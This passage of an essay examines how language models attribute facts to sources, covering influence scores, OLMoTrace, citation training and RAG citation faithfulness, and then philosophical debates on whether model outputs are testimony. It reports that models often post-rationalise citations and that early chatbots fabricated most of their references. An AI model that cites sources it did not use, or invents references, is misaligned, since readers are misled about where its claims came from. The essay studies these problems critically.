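3. Allow for the rest of the training text. If many other pages hold a weight in place, losing one page would hardly have moved it.
4. Multiply the two lists together, entry by entry, and add up the results. A high score means that the page pushed the weights in a direction that favours the answer.

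The score is *g*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(page), where *g* is a gradient and *H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the training text rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The table has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too big to invert, and all practical versions approximate it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high scores go to the text that taught the model a fact. In *Under the Influence*, they trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that seemed to support certain facts. For the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names, and those that mentioned only one if that name was fairly rare. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. They then looked at the facts that only the model trained on the full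 text had learned. Even with the best of three approximations, only 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact mentioned both names. With another, two thirds mentioned just one, and about a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

These sentences may have influenced the answer. A page that mentions Warsaw but not Poland can still make a model more likely to answer "Warsaw" to questions about capitals. But the page doesn't state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, so it isn't testimony to that fact. An influence score mixes what a model learned from people's statements with what it learned from patterns in their wording.

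Well-known facts are a further difficulty for this test. If a thousand pages give the date of Hume's death, removing any one of them barely changes the model, so by this test no page taught it the date, even though the pages together did. Sindlinger and colleagues mention that critics have faulted the method for missing such group effects and for depending heavily on chance differences between training runs.

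Another approach searches the training text for wording that matches the answer, without using the model's weights. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares an answer from an OLMo model with all of the model's training text, about 4.6 trillion tokens.

1. The system finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training text, and keeps the longest version of each. It can do this quickly because its index lists the text alphabetically from every possible starting point, so that looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary.
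2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer. A stretch counts as distinctive if it is long or contains rare words.
3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well they match the user's question and the answer as a whole.

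The slowest steps take about 4.5 seconds per answer. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer or supports it. For example, a page that called 25 August a common mistake would match as well as one that gave it as the correct date.

Exact matching also misses sources that word the same claim differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked, because each new name broke up the match. Since models learn facts best from varied wordings, exact matching will probably find only some of the sources a model learned a fact from.

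A search program can also be trained to match on more than wording. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, so the source of each answer was known. The best ordinary search method put the right article in its top ten 37.3% of the time, and a ranking program trained for the purpose did so 52.2% of the time. That is a real improvement, but each article was the only source for what it said and there were only thousands of candidates, whereas most facts have many sources among billions of pages.

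### Training a model to name its sources

Developers can train a model to remember which document a fact came from, instead of searching for the source afterwards. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this with 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier built from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on the documents and their identifiers. Then they trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and give the identifier with each answer, and tested it on the other half.

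The model's ability to cite depended heavily on where Khalifa and colleagues put the identifier. With a single identifier at the start or end of each document, the model could hardly cite. They think it had learned to connect the identifier with the whole document, and not with any one fact in it. With an identifier after every sentence, it named the right document 47.3% of the time when its answer was correct, but this lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A single identifier at the end, which adds less text, also worked reasonably well if the model first recited the rest of the document.

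Real documents were much harder. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and some newly written documents that the model could not have seen before. When they put a title after each fact, as Khalifa and colleagues had done with identifiers, only 2.5% of citations on the scientific papers were correct. They then trained the model on generated questions about what a named document said, and on generated exercises that combined facts from several documents and gave the title for each. Afterwards, a model with seven billion weights cited the right scientific paper 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% when the title appeared at the end of each passage. On the new documents, the figure rose from 2.4% to 24.4%.

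As with facts, a model can memorise a source and still fail to recall it when needed. After training that simply repeated the documents and their titles, the model could name a document 74.6% of the time when shown the full text, but only 6% of the time when shown a question and its own answer. With the practice material, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

Without such training, even a capable model may answer far more questions correctly than it can cite sources for. GPT-4.1 scored 93% for accuracy on the questions about scientific papers, but none of its citations were right. Comparing it with Huang and colleagues' own models is a little unfair, because they could make those models choose from a list of real titles but could not do this with GPT-4.1. They also cite studies of early chatbots in which 86% or more of the references were fabricated.

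A correct citation of this kind does not always identify where the model learned the fact. It does for the newly written documents, since the model had no other source. But a model has usually seen a fact from Wikipedia on many other pages already. If it cites the article "David Hume" for the date of Hume's death, it may only have learned that facts about a person tend to be in the article with that person's name. Huang and colleagues found that on Wikipedia questions, 20% of the model's citations were good before it had any training on the documents.

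### True, supported and faithful

With retrieval, a model doesn't need to remember its sources, because it can cite a document in its context and the reader can open it. The citation can still go wrong in several ways. Suppose the student asks when Hume died and the model cites a page from its search results.

| What happened | Is the date true? | Does the page support it? | Did the page lead the model to it? |
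|---|---|---|---|
| The model took the date from a biography and cited it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model had the date from training, and cited the biography because it agreed | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model had the date from training, and cited a page about Hume's tomb that doesn't give it | Yes | No | No |
| The biography misprinted the date as 26 August, and the model repeated the mistake | No | Yes | Yes |

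The student sees the same answer and citation in the first two cases. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call the second case post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the page supports the statement and also helped to cause it.

Researchers check a statement's truth against an answer key, and usually check its support by having another program judge whether the cited page implies it. A model can score higher than another on truth but lower on support. On Huang and colleagues' Wikipedia questions, GPT-4.1 gave 52.7% of the correct answers, while their best small model gave 27.6%. But the cited article supported the statement for only 23% of GPT-4.1's citations, compared with 30.9% of the small model's.

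Faithfulness is harder to measure, because neither the answer nor the cited document shows what caused the answer. Wallat and colleagues therefore tested how changing the documents affected the citations. They gave Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, real users' questions with five documents for each. When the model cited a document for a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", they added that phrase to the end of a different document and asked again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was chosen at random. A bare phrase at the end of a document doesn't support an answer, so Wallat and colleagues concluded that the model often picks citations by matching words.

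The experiment did not measure how often the model would have cited those documents without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with this comparison, using a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Among documents that the model had already cited for something else, it cited all of them without the added words and 79% to 90% with them, so the added words did not raise the citation rate.

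The added words did change some citations when they were put in relevant documents that the model had not cited. Asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though it still had the article about Ledger. Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

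Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two behaved much like the original model. The third followed the planted words slightly more often on all four sets, though the difference was statistically clear on only one. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points, but Khan and Bhuyan gave every agent the same five passages, so agents might still cite better when they search for themselves. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because an agent that answers correctly gets the same reward whichever page it cites.

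These figures do not measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. They may exaggerate the problem, because the altered page does contain the words of the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could be following that instruction when it cites such a page. The test can also miss unfaithful citations entirely. A model that always answers from memory and then carefully picks the page that best supports its answer would not be misled by four stray words, so it would pass every time even though none of its citations were faithful.

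Testers can detect that kind of model by taking the documents away. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports that six models, asked again without documents, produced the answer for 33% to 84% of the claims that the study classed as memorised, and for 10% to 60% of those that it classed as depending on the document. Measurements taken with the document present did not help distinguish the two kinds of claim, because a page that agrees with what a model is already confident of changes very little.

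Removing the page shows whether the model needed it, but the model might have used the page even if it didn't need it. Similarly, someone who saw an accident and then read about it in the newspaper may rely on both when she describes it. In such cases there may be no single right answer about where the claim came from.

One could also ask the model where it got its answer. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) examines what such a report might be based on. The model could reread the document, judge whether its answer fits with what it has stored, or use information left over from producing the answer. Only the last would resemble remembering. A model that reread the biography and found the right date there might name the biography as its source whether or not it had used it to produce the answer.

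### Retrieval without effect

Reynolds calls retrieval "decorative" when a search takes place and the answer shows signs of it, but the facts could not have reached the answer through the search. He gives three ways this can happen, which we can apply to the imaginary scholar who proves that Hume died on 24 August.

- *The index is out of date.* The search engine last updated its index before the scholar's article appeared, so it returns only the old biographies.
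- *The passage is incomplete.* Search systems usually cut documents into short pieces. One piece might end with "Biographers have always given 25 August", while the next begins "but they were wrong". If the search returns only the first piece, the article appears to support the date it refutes.
- *The match is on wording.* The search returns a page that resembles the question without answering it. Hume's nephew, a professor of law, was also called David Hume, and the page might be about him.

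In all three cases the student may see a date with a citation next to it, much as she would if the search had worked. But the scholar's discovery could not have changed that date, so the answer lacks live correction, which is the main thing retrieval should add to a trained model.

Retrieval can also fail to affect a model's answer when it returns the right page, because the model already has an answer. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that models' stored knowledge stayed central to their answers even when documents were present. A direct test is to change the date on the page and see whether the model's response changes. The model need not adopt the new date, since a good hearer sometimes rejects a claim found on a single page, but it should at least become less confident or stop citing that page for the old date. If it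 answers 25 August and cites a page that now has 24 August, the page did not inform the answer.

In July 2026, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues tried to stop a model's memory from competing with the documents it is given, in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They replaced nearly all names in the training text with labels, so a sentence about Hume's death would give the date on which PERSON184 died. The model could learn how biographies work without learning anything about Hume. When someone asks it a question, a program replaces the names in the question and the documents in the same way, then puts the real names back into the answer. The table compares a model trained this way with an ordinary model of the same size (1.7 billion weights) trained on the same text.

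| Measure | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on simple facts, no documents | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Correct on users' questions, with a search tool | 38.2% | 44.9% |
| Chose to search on those questions | 41% | 56% |
| Gave answers that the documents did not support | 21.5% | 13.2% |

Cohen and colleagues did not test citations, but their method should make post-rationalisation rare. If a model has no date for Hume's death in its weights but gives the right one after a search, the date almost certainly came from the search.

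Relying on the supplied evidence makes a model's sources easier to trace, but it also makes the model more dependent on their quality. A model that has learned nothing about Hume has no reason to doubt a page that misprints his date of death, whereas an ordinary model's own answer can act as a defeater. The researchers used small models and trained them further for each test, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a large general-purpose model.

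### Witness or pointer

If the student opens the cited biography and reads the date there, she can know it on the biographer's word. The model only directs her to the source, which it can do without beliefs about Hume, just as a library catalogue can. The transmission principle is satisfied because the biographer knew the date. A reductionist can still ask what reason she has to trust the biographer, but that is a much more familiar question than what reason she has to trust the model. It hardly matters to her whether the model got the date from the biography or found a supporting page afterwards, provided the source is good.

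However, the model still chose the page. If two biographies disagree and the model cites only one, the student won't learn about the other by opening the link. Post-rationalisation makes such one-sided citation more likely, because a model that settles on an answer and then looks for support tends to find pages that agree with that answer. The student no longer relies on the model for the date once she opens the link, but she still relies on it to select the evidence fairly.

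If the student does not open the link, she is relying on the model both for the claim that Hume died on 25 August and for the claim that the page says so. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Epistemic Alignment* that when an answer has no citations, users can only rely on the model's own testimony, which probably means accepting it unless they have some reason not to. A student who does not open the citation is in nearly the same position.

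Whether the citation mark itself is evidence depends on how the model uses citations. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are true and that it attaches a citation to every answer. Suppose also that the cited page supports 95% of the true answers and 30% of the false ones. Because true and false answers both come with citations, seeing one tells the student nothing, and she should remain 90% confident. If she opens the page and it supports the answer, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to

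9 × 0.95 / 0.30 = 28.5 to 1,

or nearly 97%. If the page does not support the answer, her confidence should fall to about 39%. All the information is in the page. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt required a citation at the end of every sentence, and many products encourage something similar. A model that left the citation out when it found no support would make the mark more informative. Readers seem to give it weight regardless, since Clark and colleagues cite a study in which even random citations increased people's trust.

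The student can partly rely on other people's checking instead of her own. If testers open a fair sample of a system's links and find that 95% of the pages support the claims, she has good reason to think the page behind her link supports the date too. Fricker asks for this sort of evidence about a particular speaker, although the student is taking the testers' word for it. The test does not show that the date is true, because the testers only compared claims with pages.

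The citation also helps her even if she never opens it. If she later hears that the biography is unreliable, she will know which belief to reconsider, which the woman with the almanac would not. But this works properly only if the citation is faithful. If the model got the date from its training and attached the biography afterwards, any mistake lies somewhere in the training text. Removing the biography from the search results would not correct it, and the next student might get the same wrong date with a different citation.

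## Whether a model's statement is testimony

The student takes the model's answer as a reason to believe that Hume died on that date, so she has received testimony in the broad sense. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, points out that Lackey's definition covers anything a hearer reasonably takes as conveying information, yet Lackey also holds that testimony comes only from persons, who have intentions and motives. Testifying in this narrower sense means telling someone something, which normally involves asserting it. Philosophers have therefore asked whether a machine can make assertions, and whether a hearer loses anything if it cannot.

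Three cases help in comparing their answers.

- A thermometer outside a window reads 12°C.
- A station plays a recording of a woman saying that the Edinburgh train leaves from platform 4. A computer plays it whenever that train is due, and nobody decides each time to do so.
- The student asks a model when Hume died, and it answers 26 August. She objects that Black's letter of that date puts the death on the previous afternoon. The model withdraws its answer and gives 25 August.

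People can evidently learn from all three. It is less clear who, if anyone, has told them anything.

### Taking responsibility for a claim

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that machines cannot testify because they cannot answer for their outputs.

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it, which includes being ready to defend it with reasons.
2. Machines cannot bear responsibility for what they do.
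3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. An output that is not testimony gives no reason for belief unless a person vouches for it.
5. So a model's output gives a reason for belief only if a person vouches for it.

In the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, someone who says that an object is solid copper rules out its being aluminium. She also commits herself to the claim that it conducts electricity, and to acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave does not grasp what he has said.

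Not everyone accepts this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion distinguishes normative accounts, which treat norms as essential to asserting, from descriptive ones. If asserting something is just expressing a belief, a speaker needs beliefs but need not be responsible for anything. The experiments with implanted facts would then matter more than any theory of blame.

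One of Sparrow and Flenady's supporting observations is also out of date. They noted that ChatGPT could report that a red thing is not green but could not stop at a red light. Models now often act on what they state. For example, a coding model that reports a failed test will usually then change the code. This makes its reports more like assertions in Brandom's sense, although it doesn't make the model responsible for them.

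Sparrow and Flenady deny that machines can be responsible, for reasons to do with remorse and punishment. They hold that someone can be responsible for a wrong only if she could feel remorse for it, and that we tell remorse from mere irritation by people's faces, voices and bodies. They say we could not make sense of that difference in something that looked like a filing cabinet. One could object that readers hold Black responsible for his letter without having seen his face, though Sparrow and Flenady could answer that those readers know he had one. They accept that this part of their argument is controversial, and say that any other reason for denying machines responsibility would serve as well.

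The claim that an output gives no reason for belief unless a person vouches for it is harder to defend. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" in front of red things. He accepts that a hearer can infer from the squawk that something red is there, because the two reliably go together. But he thinks she cannot take over a premise from the parrot, since it has not stated anything. Yet once she has inferred that something red is there, she can use that as a premise and conclude that the thing is coloured and not green. She seems to lack only someone to whom she can refer a person who disagrees.

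Sparrow and Flenady allow something similar for machines. Someone can watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track some fact, and form beliefs on that basis, but she is responsible for those beliefs. If the student has checked a hundred of the model's dates and found them correct, she has a reason to believe the next one, and Sparrow and Flenady can say that she is vouching for it herself. On this reading, their conclusion is much less alarming than it sounds, because everyone who relies on evidence takes the same responsibility.

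Sparrow and Flenady also think that somebody else has usually vouched for the machine already, without our noticing. A manufacturer vouches for the thermometer, and a railway company vouches for the recording. It is doubtful that anyone vouches for the date a chatbot gives for Hume's death, since developers usually warn users that its answers may be wrong. The person who vouches need not be able to explain how the machine works. It can be enough that she has found it reliable and that her peers respect her judgement. Sparrow and Flenady worry more about cases in which society holds someone responsible for outputs that she never endorsed and could not have checked. Presumably, they do not think it would change any of this if the model corrected its own mistake, because nobody would be to blame if the new date were wrong too.

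Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. An asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They derive the second requirement from the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. A model that developers have further trained for correctness may meet the first but still fails the second. A thermometer seems to be in the same position, since its reading is supposed to match the temperature but nobody can sanction it.

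One reply is that users can mark an answer as bad, and a developer can use the mark in training to make such answers less likely. This has the effect of a penalty, but if a sanction has to be bad for the one who receives it, models can be sanctioned only if things can go badly for them. Butlin and Viebahn also point out that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions. If an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund, for instance, the airline may have made the promise even if the chatbot cannot promise anything.

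### Respect for the hearer

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues from what speakers owe each other.

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect for the hearer.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
4. To make assertions, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
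5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

Discursive respect is a disposition to take proper account of what the other person wants from the conversation, and to act on it. If a traveller wants to know which platform her train leaves from, a speaker with this disposition tries to give her a relevant, informative and true answer. The idea builds on Paul Grice's account of conversation as a cooperative activity with rules that both sides normally follow.

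Almotahari argues that models lack this respect by appealing to a moral observation. If you walk off while someone is in the middle of a sentence, you owe them an apology or an explanation, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. In a joint activity, fairness requires each side to return the respect it receives, so if models respected us in this way, closing the tab would be at least a little rude. Some people feel that they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares this to the discomfort players feel when a video game rewards cruelty to virtual dogs, even though they know the dogs aren't real.

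The test may detect the wrong thing. Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect to creatures that disrespect can harm, for example by making them feel small. But a model might reliably work out what a user wants to know, and answer relevantly and truthfully, without being vulnerable to such harm. We would then owe it no discursive respect, even though it had the disposition that helps the hearer. Almotahari anticipates this objection and replies that nothing could serve the same function as respect without creating the same obligation. But when the student gets the right date, it is hard to see how the model's inability to feel small could have made any difference.

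Almotahari also cites the observation that training rewards plausible continuations whether or not they are true, which suggests that models are indifferent to truth. The argument is weaker for models that developers later trained on tasks with checkable answers, though rewarding a model for correct answers does not show that it cares whether they are correct.

One objection to the premise that successful assertion depends on cooperation is that small children seem to assert things before they can follow Grice's rules. Almotahari replies that children can pass on knowledge, but in a different way, and reserves "assertion" for speech that passes it on as part of a joint inquiry. Almotahari likewise accepts that an accurate model might give people knowledge without asserting anything, perhaps as a reliable clock does, or as macaques do with their calls.

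So the argument does not show that the student fails to learn the date, but it may affect what she needs to be justified in believing it. Almotahari holds that if you found out that a speaker had no respect for you, this would undermine the justification her assertion might otherwise give, unless you had independent evidence that she was reliable. If models have no such respect, a student who knows this would seem to need independent evidence that the model is reliable from the start. Almotahari does not take sides between reductionists and anti-reductionists, but this requirement for models is close to the one reductionists apply to all speakers.

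### Loudspeakers and fake testimony

Elizabeth Fricker, whose test of a trustworthy speaker includes sincerity, thinks that machines only imitate testimony. In her Oxford talk *Real and Fake Testimony*, Fricker (2023) applied the phrase "fake testimony" to the outputs of Siri, satellite navigation and ChatGPT. These outputs achieve what their makers intended by mimicking an act of communication that is not taking place. According to Freiman, she had already used the phrase in 2015 for automated railway announcements. She added that finding out a machine produced an announcement does not remove a traveller's grounds for believing it. In that case, "fake" describes what kind of thing the announcement is and has no bearing on how far to believe it.

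In her talk, Fricker also asked whether the difference in kind affects how hearers gain knowledge. Her earlier work suggests one way it might. If nobody is speaking, there is no sincerity to assess, so a hearer who is good at spotting duplicity in people cannot use that skill. The hearer has to ask instead how often the machine is right and what its makers wanted it to do.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller think that some machines make assertions. In an argument that Almotahari quotes, they ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. The message sounds the same and has the same function in both cases, and passengers gain knowledge from it for the same reason.

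Almotahari's reply is that the employee's concern for the passengers is part of the reason the passengers gain knowledge, unless she is performing a mindless task like a robot. That exception is large, because many announcers read from a screen without giving the passengers much thought. Their announcements are reliable because of the airport's database, which also feeds the computer. But if the screen shows gate 94 and the airport has only 40 gates, a human announcer may notice and ask somebody, which protects passengers whether or not she cares about them. A recording can't do this, though the model that withdrew the wrong date seems to have some of this ability.

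Christopher Green, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on testimony, goes further than Freiman and Miller. Freiman (2023) reports in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* that Green thinks some machine outputs are testimony. On Green's view, beliefs based on these outputs can have the same content and epistemic status as beliefs based on what people say, and the hearer uses the same abilities and has the same experience. Freiman objects that this would credit machines with intentions, responsibility and the capacity to be trusted. Green could answer that he credits them with none of these, since his comparisons all concern the hearer and her belief.

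Freiman's own proposal is a separate concept, AI-testimony. It leaves intention, responsibility and trust with the people and institutions behind the machine. According to Freiman, a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if

1. the output states a proposition, or she can infer one from it;
2. an AI system generates the output and delivers it with no other human directly involved;
3. she perceives the output much as she would perceive testimony from a human; and
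4. the proposition is true.

These conditions exclude the thermometer, because it does not seem like a speaker, and the station recording, because a person composed the message in advance. They also exclude a phone that reads out a text message from somebody's brother, because the testimony is the brother's. A virtual assistant that looks up the number of vaccine doses given so far and puts it into a sentence meets the conditions. So does the model in the third case when it gives the right date.

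The list is too generous as a definition of knowledge because it does not require the hearer to have any justification or the system to be reliable. A model's lucky guess would therefore give the hearer knowledge. The list works better for classifying knowledge that we already know a person has, but the classification can be arbitrary. If a program fills in the train, platform and time in a standard sentence, the announcement can count as AI-testimony, but a recording of the whole sentence cannot, even though the traveller hears the same words and has the same reasons to believe them.

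Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that inventing or revising concepts does little to answer the important questions about AI, such as when to defer to it. Bell recommends treating AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers, using the comparison as a scientist uses a model and keeping track of where it fails. This avoids having to settle whether AI systems really testify, but it still requires judging which differences matter. When a language model gives the date of Hume's death, its lack of a face probably doesn't affect whether to believe it, but a tendency to agree with the user might.

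### Instruments and make-believe

If a model's output is not testimony, it might be more like a thermometer reading. Sanford Goldberg defines an instrument-based belief as one that a person forms by relying on an instrument's output. Ernest Sosa adds that such a belief is justified only if the instrument is reliable and the user has a proper basis for assuming so, such as past success or someone's recommendation. This standard is effectively reductionist, and most users of a well-tested model could meet it.

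Freiman thinks that theories of instruments suit dials and lights but not sentences. They can explain how a green light on a charger is connected to the battery, but they leave out the proposition that the battery is full. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs whose content comes from a non-human source in ordinary language. However, a thermometer that displayed "It is 12 degrees outside" on a screen would still be an instrument.

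A better reason to distinguish models from instruments is that models make statements about many subjects. A thermometer measures one quantity, so someone who has checked it at 10 and 20 degrees has good reason to trust it at 15. A model that is right about a hundred dates of death may still be wrong about tax law. The student therefore needs to know how reliable the model is on the subject of her question, as she would with a human expert.

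Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, argues that what matters is how the hearer uses the output, and points out that neither Freiman's new category nor the debate about what models are explains when a belief is justified. A hearer who takes the output at face value is treating the source as a testifier, but if she works out something else from it, she is treating the source as an instrument. People can be treated as instruments in this way too. Someone who sets her clock ten minutes fast reads 1:55 and knows that it is 1:45. Suppose the student has found that a model always dates deaths a day late because it takes the dates from letters. She could subtract a day from the false date and know the right one.

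An instrument used in this way need not be accurate, but it does have to be stable. A clock that is always ten minutes fast is useful, whereas one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is not. When the student takes a model at face value, by contrast, her knowledge depends on its accuracy and on her own ability to filter out mistakes. Iizuka models this with two numbers. Let *a* be the proportion of outputs that are true, and *b* the probability that the hearer correctly judges an output true or false. The probability that a belief she accepts is true is then

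*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9, this is about 0.93, so a good judge could rely on quite a poor source. If *b* falls to 0.6, it is only 0.69. Iizuka doubts that we yet know how well people can filter statements from models, which may not show the same signs of unreliability as people do.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, asks how people can learn from chatbots if their outputs are literally meaningless. According to most theories of meaning, words mean something because a speaker intends to communicate, follows conventions, or has the right causal connection to what the words refer to. Mallory thinks that current chatbots meet none of these conditions, and proposes that users play a game of make-believe in which a fictional character is speaking and the words mean something within the game.

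Make-believe can convey facts about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is in the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Mallory thinks we also use a pocket calculator through make-believe. It does not understand numerals, but we treat it as if it answered our questions, and its outputs systematically match the correct answers. Mallory sees the same kind of make-believe in Sosa's description of a thermometer as answering a question about the temperature. People can also play make-believe with a Ouija board, but nobody should believe its answers, because nothing makes them match the facts.

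The account also allows a kinder view of people who become attached to chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote an early chatbot that imitated a therapist, and in a well-known story, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum concluded that she was deluded. Mallory thinks she was more like someone who cries at a play. She would presumably have worried about switching the program off at night if she had thought it was a person.

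One objection is that a student who asks a model for the date of an event does not seem to be pretending anything. Mallory can reply that the pretence is as slight as with a calculator, and concedes that some users do have false beliefs about chatbots. Another is that the pretence is unnecessary if Lederman and Mahowald are right that model text can get its meaning from human authors. Either way, Mallory separates the question of meaning from the question of knowledge, which depends on how each system works and what its developers trained it on.

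### Informants and sources of information

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell us things, from sources of information, which we learn from by observing them. The same person can be both, even in a single letter. Black tells his reader when Hume died. If the handwriting is shaky, she might also be able to tell that Black was upset, although he has not told her so.

The thermometer is only a source of information. The station recording passes on what an informant said, although the woman who made it may not know that the train is running today. The model is harder to classify. It responds to the student's question, and she can challenge its answer, so it is useful in much the way an informant is. But Almotahari suggests that models may be indicators, like clocks, because they lack the cooperative attitude of someone who tells us things.

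Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that people already treat AI outputs as testimony on many subjects. They judge whether the outputs are true, challenge them, accept corrections and cite them as sources. But they dismiss the same systems' statements about their own inner states, and Petruzella finds no principled reason for the difference. One possible reason is that it is much harder to check whether a model is in pain than to check a date, which users can look up in other sources. That would justify more caution about statements on inner states, but not automatic dismissal. The fact that people treat AI systems as informants also does not show that they are informants.

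The strongest claims that it matters whether a mind is behind the words come from outside academic philosophy. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, TsviBT argues that readers want access to the thinking that produced a text. A person who asserts something stakes her reputation on it. Others can ask her what she meant, trace her claim back to its origin, and see whether she changes her mind. TsviBT holds that model text offers none of this, because no mind is investigating the subject or will correct itself later. The post's conclusion is that people should not share model text as if someone had written it.

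Commenters objected that models do investigate and correct themselves. One pointed to GPT-5, which wrote code and fixed its own errors while working on a scientific problem. TsviBT replied that the investigation that matters is the kind that creates new concepts, and another commenter complained that most people don't mean this by "investigation". The critics seem right about the ordinary meaning. The student can also question the model by raising objections and getting replies, which she can't do with Joseph Black. But she can't damage the model's reputation in a way that matters to it, or count on it to remember her objection next week.

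Another comment shows when it matters who wrote a statement. The Collatz conjecture says that repeatedly applying a simple rule to any positive whole number always leads eventually to 1. If someone posted a 2,000-digit exception that was easy to check, it would be just as valuable if a model had produced it, because readers could check it themselves. A collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of abuses they had seen would be worthless if a model had made them up, because readers believe the veterans on the grounds that they were there. Hume's date of death is somewhere in between. Neither the model nor the biographers were there, but a reader can check the date against letters from people who were.

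TsviBT says that model text someone posts under her own name is not *her* testimony, whether or not it is testimony at all. One commenter compares the practice to hiring a ghostwriter. But if she checks every sentence and is willing to defend it, she has done what Sparrow and Flenady ask of a person who vouches for a machine. Her readers can then hold her to the claims, even though they learn little about how she thinks.

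### Which disputes change what a hearer may believe

The table shows how some of these views classify the three cases. A few entries extend a view to a case that the view's defenders do not discuss.

| View | Thermometer | Recorded announcement | Model that corrects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony requires someone responsible | Not testimony | The railway's testimony, if it answers for the message | Testimony only if a person answers for it |
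| Assertion requires respect for the hearer | Not an assertion | Perhaps an assertion by the woman who recorded it | Not an assertion |
| Machines give fake testimony | A natural sign | Fake testimony | Fake testimony |
| AI-testimony is a separate category | Not AI-testimony | Not AI-testimony | AI-testimony |
| Chatbots speak only in make-believe | Answers questions only in a game | Has literal meaning, because a person said it | Has meaning only in a game |

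The defenders of these views disagree in nearly every column, but all can accept that a hearer may learn from each of the three if it is reliable and she has good reason to think so. To that extent, they disagree only about words. If Fricker and Freiman agreed to call the model's answer an "output", neither would have to change their view on whether the student should believe it.

The classification matters more when the student knows nothing about the model. If its answer is testimony in the anti-reductionists' sense, she may accept it unless she has a reason for doubt. If it is an instrument reading, Sosa requires her to first have some basis for trusting the instrument. But calling the answer testimony is not enough to justify accepting it, because the default trust that Reid and Burge defended depends on what speakers are like. Models could have a comparable tendency to tell the truth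 without being able to make assertions.

It can also matter whether a person or company takes responsibility for a model's output. If an airline honours whatever its chatbot promises, a customer can rely on a promised refund even if the chatbot got the airline's policy wrong, because the promise itself entitles her to the money. A guarantee cannot make a factual claim true, such as a date given for Hume's death. But a publisher that paid compensation for every wrong date would have a strong incentive to check its dates, and that would be evidence that they were right.

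Correcting mistakes makes a difference that most of these classifications overlook. Suppose that 90% of a model's dates are right, and that when the student asks "Are you sure?" it stands by 95% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. If it stands by its answer, the odds that the date is right rise from 9 to 1 to

9 × 0.95 / 0.40 ≈ 21 to 1,

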